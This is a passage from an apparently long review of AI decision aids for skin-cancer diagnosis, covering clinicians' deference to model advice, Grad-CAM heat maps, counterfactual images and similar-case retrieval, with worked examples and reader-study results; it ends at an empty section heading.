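Beginners gain more from a decision aid than experts do, but they also defer to it more often. In the main experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, the least experienced readers changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the model's output, while experts changed 14.7%.

Confidence also mattered. The researchers inferred it from speed, counting an answer as confident if the reader gave it faster than his or her own average. When experts disagreed with the model's top diagnosis, they switched about 30% of the time if they were confident and 54% if they weren't. The aid raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points on diagnoses they were unsure about but didn't improve it on those they were confident about. The least experienced readers tended to accept contradictory advice even when they were confident.

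From this, Tschandl and colleagues suggest that experts who are confident in a diagnosis should ignore the aid. The rule depends on confident experts usually being right, as they were in this experiment. But a fast answer may just mean that the image was easy. In the study by Maron and colleagues, dermatologists rated their confidence directly. When the model disagreed with them, their confidence before seeing its advice had averaged 63% for right answers and 61% for wrong ones. Ignoring the model whenever they felt confident would therefore have preserved similar proportions of their right and wrong answers.

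An experiment in radiology found far larger losses than any of these, and experience gave only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures don't transfer directly to skin lesions, but they show that bad advice can reduce specialists' accuracy by much more than the modest losses Tschandl and colleagues found.

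Groh and colleagues found that physicians working without help were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Advice from the weaker model widened this gap by five points among primary care physicians, even though the model was about equally accurate on both skin tones. There was no clear sign that the gap widened among dermatologists. The researchers suggest that generalists may not know which diagnoses they can rule out on dark skin, which would make advice of the same quality harder for them to judge when the patient's skin is dark.

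### False alarms and false reassurance

A wrong prediction can be a false alarm, where the model calls a nevus a melanoma, or false reassurance, where it calls a melanoma benign. Clinicians seem to resist false reassurance better than false alarms, but the evidence is indirect because the main results combine cases where the model's advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

In the study by Maron and colleagues, 72% of the dermatologists' switches were from benign to malignant. This is partly because the model called more lesions malignant than they did, so they had more chances to switch in that direction. The sensitivity and specificity of the dermatologists and the model allow a rough correction for this. Out of 100 images, half of them melanomas, the dermatologists called about 44 malignant and the model about 53, and they disagreed on 37. The model must therefore have called about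 23 lesions malignant that the dermatologists called benign, and about 14 benign that they called malignant. The dermatologists switched on roughly half of the 23 and a third of the 14.

So clinicians changed their answers more readily when the model called a lesion malignant than when it called one benign. The published averages don't show how many of the four correct answers they abandoned per 100 images were for melanomas, which is the figure that matters most for safety.

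Tschandl and colleagues also found that readers leaned toward malignant diagnoses. Readers switched between a benign and a malignant diagnosis at a malignancy probability of less than 25%, instead of the 50% expected if they treated missed cancers and false alarms alike. Nobody had told them to use a lower threshold. It caught more cancers than a 50% threshold would have and gave a better balance of sensitivity and specificity.

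Dermatologists also say they would respond more to a malignant suggestion from AI than to a benign one. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they thought benign if AI suggested it was malignant, while 73% said a benign suggestion wouldn't make them less likely to biopsy a lesion they suspected was malignant. Doctors may act differently with real patients than they say they would in a survey.

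This caution leaves clinicians more exposed to false alarms, and some software produces many of them by design. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed the first 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI assessment. The software had high sensitivity, but its diagnosis matched the pathologist's in only 28.6% of cases. The researchers explain that such a program might label a lesion a melanoma when it assigns only a 5% chance of melanoma and a 95% chance of a harmless nevus. A dermatologist who sees only the label cannot tell this from a confident diagnosis.

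Doctors sometimes accept a model's reassurance that a lesion is benign. Tschandl and colleagues asked eleven physicians to reconsider lesions they had examined in person before surgical removal, without telling them that these were their own patients. After seeing the model's probabilities, the physicians changed from "excise" to "monitor" in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, with no matching increase in cancers left in place. With only 79 lesions, 15 of them melanomas, the set was too small to rule out an occasional switch from excising a cancer to monitoring it.

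To resist false reassurance, a doctor must also have already suspected melanoma. If she thinks the lesion is a nevus, a benign suggestion matches her own diagnosis.

### Mistakes that the model and the doctor share

Two readers' errors are correlated when they misclassify the same images more often than they would by chance. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) looked for such images in a public dermoscopy collection. They trained five kinds of CNN and tested each image on networks that hadn't trained on it. All five kinds misclassified the same 823 images. To estimate how much overlap chance would produce, the researchers randomly shuffled each network's mistakes among the images 100,000 times. The shuffled mistakes usually coincided on zero to three images.

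The networks had similar designs and shared training data, so they might have had the same weaknesses, ones that doctors don't have. To check, Cino and colleagues asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, to diagnose 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists did not see the networks' suggestions.

| | Images all networks got right | Images all networks got wrong |
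|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' accuracy | 66.2% | 29.6% |
| Agreement with the reference diagnosis (Cohen's kappa) | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Agreement among the dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.456 | 0.275 |

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so the experts did barely better than chance on the difficult images. Image quality explains some of this, since the dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images that were blurred or otherwise poor. Wrong reference diagnoses probably don't explain much, because a tissue examination had confirmed the diagnosis for 245 of the 254 difficult images where the researchers could trace its source.

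This complicates any study that compares clinicians' performance when the model is right and when it is wrong. In this experiment, accuracy differed by almost 37 percentage points between the two sets of images, even though nobody had received any advice. Physicians in a study by Han and colleagues did worse on images that the model misclassified, but Cino and colleagues point out that those images may have been difficult whatever the model suggested. Tschandl and colleagues avoided the problem by altering the output on images that the model had classified correctly, and Maron and colleagues avoided it by comparing each answer with the same dermatologist's first answer.

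Dermatologists' errors overlap much less with a single model's ordinary mistakes. In the study by Maron and colleagues, dermatologists were initially right on about 67% of the images the model got right and 56% of those it got wrong. They and the model were both wrong on 8% of the images, compared with about 6% if their errors had been unrelated. Cino and colleagues chose images that every network got wrong, so 29.6% is a poor estimate of how well dermatologists do on a model's typical mistake.

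But when a doctor and the model make the same mistake, a suggestion without an explanation gives her no reason to reconsider, and the agreement reassures her. In Maron and colleagues' study, dermatologists changed only 1% of these answers, and their average confidence in them rose from 62% to 70%, even though the model's confidence averaged only 36%.

The difficult images in the study by Cino and colleagues included 58 melanomas for which the dermatologists reached a majority diagnosis. The majority recognised 31, so specialists who held to their own judgment could still catch about half of the melanomas that every network had misclassified. The majority mistook six others for another cancer or precancerous growth, which a doctor would still normally biopsy or treat, and the remaining 21 for something benign, usually a nevus. An aid that also called those 21 benign would have confirmed the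 experts' mistake.

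## Heat maps and altered images

A heat map could give a doctor a reason to reconsider even when she and the model agree. If the brightest area covers a ruler beside the lesion, for example, the prediction probably has a poor basis. Grad-CAM is the usual technique for making heat maps.

### How Grad-CAM works

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed the method for CNNs that developers have already trained. It uses the network's last layer of filters. Each of these filters produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that shows how strongly the filter responded to each part of the photograph. To explain a diagnosis such as melanoma, the software:

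1. takes the network's raw score for melanoma, y
2. calculates the gradient for each cell of each feature map, which is how fast y would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly
3. averages the gradients across each feature map to get that map's weight, α
4. multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results together, cell by cell
5. replaces negative totals with zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph

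In symbols, A_k is feature map k, A_k,ij is the number in its row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k,ij

heat map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k)

Suppose a network has two feature maps with four cells each. The photograph shows a nevus on the left and an ink mark at the top right, and the network classifies the lesion as a melanoma. The gradients for Map 1 are 0.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.5. Those for Map 2 are −0.1, −0.3, −0.4 and 0, which average −0.2.

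| Part of the photograph | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × Map 1 − 0.2 × Map 2 | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (nevus) | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Top right (ink) | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bottom left (nevus) | 1 | 3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom right (bare skin) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the corner with the ink lights up, which would give a dermatologist good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

The last step also leaves the map blank on the left, where the negative totals mean that the nevus itself counted against melanoma. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they probably belong to other categories, and maps that keep them sometimes highlight more than the chosen category. If the network has a single raw score for melanoma versus nevus, a map for "nevus" reverses the weights. It would show 0.4 at the top left, 0.1 at the bottom left and nothing on the ink. A dermatologist would need both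 maps to see that the lesion counted against melanoma and the ink counted for it. Programs also commonly rescale each map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour, which would make the 0.4 on one map look as strong as the 1.8 on the other.

Heat maps are coarse, too. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the heat map was a 14 × 14 grid, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide. Enlarging the grid smooths the edges between cells but adds no detail, so the map can't single out a tiny black dot.

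### How ink caused false alarms

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, photographed 130 lesions with and without the ink and ran the images through a CNN approved as a medical device in Europe. They then cropped the inked photographs to leave only the lesion. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

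| Photographs | Melanomas caught | Nevi wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 |

Ink lowered specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, more than tripling the false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink had appeared more often in the melanoma photographs used for training. Their heat maps, made with a simpler gradient method than Grad-CAM, also highlighted the ink.

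The strongest evidence that ink affected the score is the comparison of the same lesions with and without it. A heat map alone would only have raised the suspicion. Cropped images also produced fewer false alarms than uncropped images of unmarked skin, so something else around the lesion, or the lesion's size in the frame, probably affected the score as well.

A dermatologist who knows about this problem doesn't need a heat map to deal with it, because she can see the ink and crop the photograph. A heat map would be more useful for finding a misleading feature that nobody had thought of.

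### Where, but not why

Usually the image has no ink, and the bright area falls on the lesion. The map then shows which part of the lesion raised the score, but not which feature of that part raised it. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap. Suppose the map for a melanoma diagnosis highlights the lower left of a lesion. A dermatologist who finds a sign of melanoma there will assume that the model used it, but the model may have responded to something else in the same place. Chanda and colleagues see this as a form of confirmation bias, because the doctor finds what she expected to find.

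*Ensemble Method of Convolutional Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph* reports a case in which a dermatologist examined a difficult lesion that the program had classified as a melanoma. The lesion had an irregular mesh of pigment lines on the left and a blue-white veil on the left and in the middle. The heat map centred on the left part, so the program may have been responding to the mesh, the veil, or some pattern that dermatologists have no name for. The last is possible because, as Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) note in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, these networks aren't limited to features that people have defined. Some aids try to avoid this ambiguity by outlining a region and naming the sign in it.

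A heat map can centre on the lesion even when the model's diagnosis is wrong. If a model classifies a nevus as melanoma because of a dark patch, the map will highlight that patch, just as it might in a real melanoma.

Heat maps can help dermatologists catch errors only if odd-looking maps accompany wrong predictions more often than right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 lesions right and 20 wrong, and the bright area falls mainly outside the lesion in 8 of the 80 and 6 of the 20. Odd maps are then three times as common among the wrong predictions as among the right ones. But a dermatologist who rejected every prediction with an odd map would reject 8 right predictions to catch 6 errors, and would miss the other 14 errors because their maps looked normal.

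### A useful clue outside the lesion

Some of those eight correct predictions might depend on the surrounding skin for a good reason. In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler recall that AI had done much better than experts at recognising pigmented actinic keratoses, which are precancerous growths caused by long-term sun damage. They suspected that the experts concentrated on the lesion and overlooked the skin around it.

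Tschandl and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for all their training images and used hand-drawn outlines to compare the maps' average brightness outside and inside each lesion. The outside-to-inside ratio was 0.48 for actinic keratoses and 0.32 for the other diagnoses. The lesion was still brighter on average, but the surroundings mattered relatively more for actinic keratoses. The researchers concluded that the model had picked up sun damage in the surrounding skin. The maps showed only that the background mattered, and the researchers inferred the reason from their knowledge of the disease.

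They then tested whether the clue helped people. After a 30-minute introduction to dermoscopy, 189 medical students with no previous training in skin cancer detection diagnosed 25 images, six of them actinic keratoses. The lecturer then told them to look for sun-damaged skin around actinic keratoses, and the students repeated the test. They recognised 47.3% of the actinic keratoses, up from 32.5%, and their overall accuracy rose from 55.2% to 59.1%. The six actinic keratoses account for about 3.6 of the 3.9 points, and accuracy on the other images barely changed, so the students don't seem to have improved simply by choosing "actinic keratosis" more often.

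The students saw the same images twice in a row, and the study doesn't seem to have had a control group that repeated the test without the clue. Practice could therefore explain some of the gain, although it would be odd for practice to help with only one diagnosis. The result also doesn't prove that the model used sun damage, because a clue can help students whether or not the model relied on it.

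### Altering the image until the prediction flips

A counterfactual image is an altered copy of a photograph that shows how the lesion would have to look for the model to change its prediction. A heat map shows which areas of the photograph influenced the prediction, and a counterfactual image can partly show why. For example, if a heat map highlights the skin around a lesion, a counterfactual image can show that the prediction flips when that skin has fewer brown spots.

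In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used such images to examine five classifiers, including two consumer smartphone apps. They published the final version in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

For each classifier, the researchers trained a second network to alter photographs. The altered copies had to resemble the original, look realistic and produce the desired prediction, and the training discouraged changes that had no effect on the classifier. The network made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph. The researchers compared these two versions with each other instead of with the original, in case the network changed every image in some irrelevant way.

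Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which. They chose the image that looked more like a melanoma and listed the differences they noticed. Across thousands of images, the most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion. Like dermatologists, all the classifiers usually treated darker pigment as a sign of melanoma. The one exception was a classifier tested on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on.

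Many pairs also differed in the surrounding skin. In dermoscopic images, hair was usually associated with a benign prediction. Brown spots on the background skin shifted some classifiers toward "benign" and others toward "malignant". In ordinary photographs, darker background skin was consistently associated with malignant predictions, most noticeably in a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The altered images couldn't separate the effects of skin tone and lighting, but DeGrave and colleagues point out that either could lead to worse predictions for patients with dark skin.

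Some changes, such as a pinker tint, affected the whole image. To test the effect of tint directly, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images. Pinker images led to more benign predictions from one classifier and more malignant ones from another, as the altered images had suggested. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in one classifier's output, which could change the classification of a borderline lesion. Heat maps are badly suited to finding such problems because a tint has no particular location. DeGrave and colleagues suspect that heat maps would have missed most of their findings, including the effects of darker pigment and of the number of colours in a lesion.

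Altered images can expose some wrong predictions. One of the apps called a benign lesion a melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. A dermatologist who saw grooves appear in the "benign" version would have a reason to discount the alarm. But the same app raised another false alarm because of dark pigment and an irregular pigment pattern, and the dermatologists on the research team said they would have biopsied that lesion for the same reason. That medically sensible explanation would only have reinforced the doctor's mistake.

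The app whose predictions best matched the dermatologists' impressions of the altered images was not the most accurate classifier, so predictions can rest on signs familiar to dermatologists and still be wrong.

Clinics would also face practical problems. DeGrave and colleagues had to train ten image-altering networks, one for each combination of classifier and image type, and discarded copies that had visible flaws or failed to flip the prediction. Newer methods may produce fewer flawed images. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* found that eye specialists could hardly tell altered retinal photographs from real ones. However, DeGrave and colleagues were auditing the classifiers and didn't test whether seeing altered images would help doctors reject more wrong predictions.

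### Objections to explaining a model afterwards

Heat maps and altered images are both post hoc explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against relying on them in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). A simplified account of a model can't match the model in every case, because an account that did would be as complicated as the model itself. Users also have to work out for themselves why a highlighted region matters. Rudin recommends building models whose reasoning people can follow directly.

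Chanda and colleagues share her concern about highlighted regions, but they note that such models often perform worse. For skin lesions, the loss may be small. Allen and colleagues report that sign-based models, like the one Chanda and colleagues built, did about as well as comparable models that only classify.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, go further and question whether doctors need explanations of individual predictions. They argue that thorough testing, including on data from other hospitals, is a more direct way to show that a model is reliable. Chanda and colleagues reply that testing is important but clinicians also need transparency to build justified trust.

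Testing doesn't tell a doctor which predictions are wrong, though, so explanations would still be worth showing if they helped her recognise those.

Both objections are weaker when researchers use these methods to audit a model. Winkler and colleagues could add ink and see what happened, and DeGrave and colleagues could shift the colours of 20,260 images. A doctor with one patient and one heat map can't check her interpretation this way.

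### Clinicians who saw heat maps beside wrong predictions

There is little direct evidence in dermatology about whether heat maps help clinicians catch a model's errors. In 2024, Chanda and colleagues knew of only one large reader study of explanations in dermoscopy, and its participants mostly ignored the explanations. Xu and colleagues have since included heat maps in an experiment on written explanations.

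Other studies have measured whether people like heat maps or find them sensible. Allen and colleagues describe a study by Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues that compared five visual techniques on melanoma classifiers. The regions Grad-CAM highlighted overlapped most with the areas two dermatologists considered relevant, and the dermatologists preferred Grad-CAM and a variant of it to the other techniques. But a technique that highlighted the most suspicious-looking part of every lesion would also do well on this test, even if its maps were unrelated to the model's predictions. In breast imaging, heat maps were associated with greater trust and understanding among clinicians, but this doesn't show that the clinicians caught more errors either.

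Selvaraju and colleagues came closer to testing whether heat maps reveal a model's weaknesses. They showed untrained users explanations from two networks that had made identical predictions. A more detailed version of Grad-CAM helped the users identify the stronger network. However, choosing the better model is a different task from noticing that a particular prediction is wrong.

The most direct test comes from hospital medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. Some cases came with predictions from a standard model, and others with predictions from a model that the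 researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw Grad-CAM heat maps. Without help, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

| Model's predictions | Change without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

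With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did about two points better than those who didn't, but the 95% interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The maps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would have made up less than two-thirds of the loss. About two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that a model could be biased in this way.

Dermatologists might do better with heat maps of skin lesions, because interpreting such images is their specialty, whereas the hospital clinicians weren't radiologists. But the biased models' heat maps should have been relatively easy to question. The age-biased model's maps, for instance, highlighted areas of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. When a model mistakes a nevus for a melanoma, the map may highlight the nevus itself, so even a specialist would see less sign of an error.

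## Similar past cases as evidence

A similar-case display uses content-based image retrieval to show a dermatologist other lesions she can compare with the one she is diagnosing. A heat map that highlights a nevus gives her little to check, because she was already looking at the nevus.

### How the software finds similar cases

Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, started with a CNN trained to classify lesions. Just before the layer that produces the diagnosis, the network reduces each photograph to a list of 2,048 numbers, called a feature vector. One group of numbers might be high when the lesion has a brown mesh of lines and another when it has blue clumps, although nobody usually knows exactly what each number stands for. The software then:

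1. computes and stores a vector for every image in a library of diagnosed lesions
2. computes the vector for the new lesion
3. measures how similar the new vector is to each stored one
4. shows the images with the highest similarity

The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a new lesion with numbers a_i and a stored image with numbers b_i:

similarity = Σ_i a_i b_i / (√(Σ_i a_i²) × √(Σ_i b_i²))

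The result is 1 if the two vectors have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose that each vector had only two numbers, and that the new lesion's were (3, 4). Its similarity to a stored image with (8, 15) is (3 × 8 + 4 × 15) / (5 × 17), or 0.99. Here is the top of the list for an invented library:

| Rank | Vector | Similarity | Known diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 15) | 0.99 | Nevus |
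| 2 | (5, 12) | 0.97 | Melanoma |
| 3 | (4, 3) | 0.96 | Melanoma |
| 4 | (7, 24) | 0.94 | Melanoma |
| 5 | (15, 8) | 0.91 | Nevus |
| 6 | (12, 5) | 0.86 | Melanoma |
| 7 | (24, 7) | 0.80 | Melanoma |

If the display shows five similar past cases, three are melanomas and two are nevi. Tschandl and colleagues treated such shares as probabilities, which here would be 0.6 for melanoma and 0.4 for nevus.

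### Mixed labels and matching labels

Suppose the model predicts melanoma for a lesion and shows the dermatologist the five most similar past cases with their diagnoses. If two of them, including the closest match, were harmless, the dermatologist has reason to look at the lesion again.

Some displays show only cases that share the predicted diagnosis. Here, the software would skip the two nevi and show the dermatologist five melanomas that resemble her patient's lesion, the images ranked 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. If the model had predicted nevus, she would have seen only nevi. Either way the display supports the prediction, and it can expose a mistake only if even the best matches look nothing like the lesion. In a library with thousands of melanomas, some will probably resemble almost any dark mole.

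*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested showing lay people similar past cases whose labels matched the model's prediction. Their accuracy rose by 10.9 points when the model was right and fell by 17.0 points when it was wrong. With the prediction alone, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. Chance could explain such small differences between the two displays, but one would expect both effects to be larger when the cases shown always agree with the model.

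Mixed labels also appear beside correct predictions, so they are harder to interpret than the invented example suggests. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, the Zurich study with nine readers, reports how often the six retrieved images had the same diagnosis as the lesion. For nevi, 95% of the images matched. For melanomas, only 69% did, so about two of the six showed something else. A dermatologist who distrusted every mixed set would doubt many correct melanoma predictions.

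A lesion can be a melanoma even when most of the similar past cases shown with it are benign. Tschandl and colleagues retrieved 16 similar cases for each lesion in the smallest of their three image collections and tested two rules. Calling a lesion malignant when at least half of the similar cases were melanomas caught 52% of the melanomas. Lowering the threshold to four of the 16 caught 84%, but specificity fell from 90% to 68%. These figures are imprecise because the test set held fewer than 50 melanomas, but a dermatologist using such a display should not rely on the majority diagnosis.

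### Retrieval compared with the classifier

The 2018 experiments, published in final form in the *British Journal of Dermatology* in 2019, tested whether neighbours' diagnoses are as accurate as the classifier's own output. The table shows the results with 16 neighbours. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher malignancy score than a randomly chosen benign lesion.

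| Collection | Possible diagnoses | Accuracy: neighbours, classifier | AUC: neighbours, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 888 images | 3 | 74.4%, 73.1% | 0.842, 0.830 |
| 2,750 images | 3 | 75.9%, 70.8% | 0.806, 0.810 |
| 16,691 images | 8 | 62.4%, 64.5% | 0.852, 0.847 |

Diagnosing lesions from similar past cases worked about as well as using the classifier. In the largest collection, using only two cases lowered the AUC to 0.791. Using more than 16 didn't consistently improve accuracy.

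This supports replacing a bare number with images, but it also suggests a limit, because the neighbours and the classifier's probabilities come from the same network. If the network has confused a melanoma with a nevus, the melanoma's vector probably lies among those of nevi, so most of its neighbours will be nevi. Counting labels would then repeat the mistake. To catch it, the dermatologist would have to compare the images herself and notice that the melanoma differs from its supposed matches.

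Tschandl and colleagues suspected that a person who picked out the most relevant cases would do better than their method, which simply counted the diagnoses of all the retrieved cases. They also suspected that users would know to disregard the model if the retrieved cases looked nothing like the lesion. They left both ideas for later studies. MetaOptima, which funded the work, offers clinicians a retrieval tool, but the experiments didn't use it.

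Retrieval has one clear advantage over an ordinary classifier, which can only choose among the diagnoses it trained on. The researchers took networks trained on three diagnoses and tested them on the collection with eight. They used mean average precision, which measures how well a method ranks the true cases of each diagnosis above the other images, with 1 as a perfect score. The classifiers scored 0.184 and 0.198, while the same networks scored 0.368 and 0.403 when they retrieved 32 neighbours from a library containing all eight diagnoses.

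A clinic could add photographs of skin lymphoma to its library, and the system could then retrieve them as similar cases even though the network was never trained on that diagnosis. Retraining works better where possible, since a classifier trained on all eight diagnoses scored 0.598.

### What readers did with similar cases

The earliest of the three reader studies, *How Users Perceive Content-Based Image Retrieval for Identifying Skin Images* (Sadeghi, Chilana and Atkins, 2018), tested novices. Sixteen graduate students had a ten-minute lesson on four kinds of lesion, then classified 20 images without help and 20 with the 15 most similar images from the library. The order of the two conditions was randomized. Accuracy was about 52% without help and 61% with the similar images.

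| Lesion | Right without similar images | Right with similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 50 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Melanoma | 37 of 80 | 49 of 80 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 49 of 80 | 57 of 80 |
| Seborrheic keratosis (a harmless, often warty growth) | 29 of 80 | 19 of 80 |

The decline for seborrheic keratosis wasn't statistically significant. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that the library held too few examples, so the students would have seen neighbours from other categories. But all but four of the images differed between the two conditions, and each row is based on only five images per condition, so the five keratoses shown with similar images may have been harder. The same problem makes the overall gain less certain.

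The students' confidence also rose, by 6.6 percentage points for right answers and 2.5 for wrong ones. Eleven students who had searched for medical images before rated their trust in those earlier results at 54.5% and in the retrieved images at 59.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the much larger 2020 experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, similar images did not help trained readers, although probabilities from the same network did. Readers also took longer with the images, averaging 16.5 seconds per answer, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities and 5.6 seconds with no help.

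Readers could click on a thumbnail to enlarge it, but they rarely did, and they did so even less as they went through more cases. The researchers took this to mean that readers were ignoring the display. Readers may instead have learned to judge the thumbnails without enlarging them, but that would probably have made them somewhat more accurate. The researchers' explanation is that similar images leave the hardest step to the reader, who has to work out a diagnosis from the resemblance. In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, they attribute this to the laziness of human minds.

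The study tested deliberately wrong advice only with the probabilities, so nobody knows whether similar images would have helped these readers catch the errors. If readers ignore a display, it can't help them catch errors, but it is also unlikely to mislead them.

The nine readers in the Zurich study, one dermatologist and eight residents, did far better. Their accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9% when they saw six neighbours with coloured borders marking the diagnoses. This might be because the diagnoses were quick to count and the most common one was right 89% of the time. On average, the readers would have scored higher by always choosing the most common diagnosis, and only the dermatologist and one resident did better than that.

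Almost 80% of the Zurich images were nevi, so a reader who answered "nevus" every time would also have scored nearly 80%. In the first round, readers mistook other lesions for melanoma 171 times, and most of those lesions were nevi. With the neighbours, they made this mistake 81 times. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning that most lesions in the set were nevi. That can't explain all of it, because readers also missed fewer melanomas, 14 of 64 instead of 21.

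This study comes closest to showing whether similar cases help readers resist a wrong suggestion. Across 900 readings, readers corrected 224 wrong answers and abandoned 20 right ones. In 12 of those 20, the reader switched to the majority diagnosis among the similar cases, which was wrong. The majority was wrong in about 97 readings, but the paper doesn't report how many of those the readers had right at first. If it was half, they abandoned 12 of about 48 right answers and kept about 75%.

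In the study by Maron and colleagues, dermatologists saw only a diagnosis and a confidence score, and they resisted 61% of wrong advice. Comparing this with the Zurich estimate gives weak evidence that similar cases helped, because the Zurich estimate depends on a guess and a small number of cases, and the two studies used different readers and images.

The Zurich readers' confidence rose from 3.35 to 4.03 out of 5 for right answers and from 2.72 to 2.90 for wrong ones. As with the students, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers widened, which is useful, but readers also became slightly more confident in their mistakes.

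More recent evidence is limited. Allen and colleagues found in 2024 that only 8 of 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer focused on how people interact with it. Xu and colleagues' experiment is more recent, but it used a display with matching labels, so it did not test what dermatologists would do with mixed labels.

### When the closest case isn't close

The software always returns the nearest images, however different they are from the lesion, unless developers set a minimum similarity. Showing doctors the similarity score may not help, because even images with a different diagnosis can score almost as high as those with the same one. In the three collections that Tschandl and colleagues used, the average similarity between a test lesion and the whole library was about 0.63. Images with the same diagnosis averaged 0.67, and those with a different one 0.60. A doctor might therefore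 take an image labelled "63% similar" for a good match when it is no closer to the lesion than the average image in the library.

Counting labels also puts rare diseases at a disadvantage. If a library has only three photographs of skin lymphoma, a display of 16 neighbours can include at most three lymphomas (19%), even if they are the three best matches. A doctor would have to consider their rank and appearance.

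Lookalike diagnoses may be a problem as well as rare ones. In the Zurich study, two groups each made up no more than about 2% of the library. For dermatofibroma, a benign lump, the closest image always had the right diagnosis, though there were only about ten test images. For the group that includes actinic keratosis and squamous cell carcinoma, the closest image had the right diagnosis only 59% of the time. The researchers suggest that the few examples in this group may have looked too much like harmless sun spots or seborrheic keratoses.

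Another problem is that images can look alike but show different diseases. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019) describes a "semantic gap" between what a computer extracts from an image and what the image means to the user. Some evaluations don't account for this gap. *Exploring Content Based Image Retrieval for Highly Imbalanced Melanoma Data* (2021) counted a retrieved image as similar if its colour, spread and texture matched, even if the lesion had a different shape. A system could score 100% on this test while retrieving nevi for a melanoma, even though an irregular shape helps distinguish the two.

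Sadeghi and colleagues list lighting, contrast, rulers and hair among the factors that make decisions harder. These could also affect which images the software retrieves. A network that associates violet ink with melanoma might match an inked nevus with inked melanomas. The retrieved images could then reveal the problem more clearly than a heat map, because a dermatologist would see ink in one after another, though a difference in lighting would be easier to miss.

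The cases a system can show also depend on whose skin is in its library. Baldi, Murace and colleagues (2009), in *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system*, built an early library from 24,804 dermoscopic images of 3,415 patients, all of them white. For a patient with dark skin, such a library can offer only lesions on light skin. The doctor would notice the difference in skin tone but might not know whether the resemblance between the lesions was still useful evidence. Good examples on dark skin would be especially useful to generalists, who seemed to have more trouble judging advice about dark skin in the study by Groh and colleagues.

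Developers could add examples of lesions on dark skin to the library of past cases without retraining the network. But a network trained almost entirely on light skin may be poor at judging which lesions on dark skin are alike, so adding examples might not be enough.

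## Explanations that name dermoscopic features

When an aid shows similar past cases, a dermatologist has to work out which resemblances matter. A feature-based explanation gives her a specific claim to check, for example that the lesion has black dots near its edge. Allen and colleagues found eight papers on skin cancer tools that used text explanations based on familiar dermatological signs. Two large reader studies, both led from the German Cancer Research Center, have tested such explanations on clinicians.

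### How the model learns the signs

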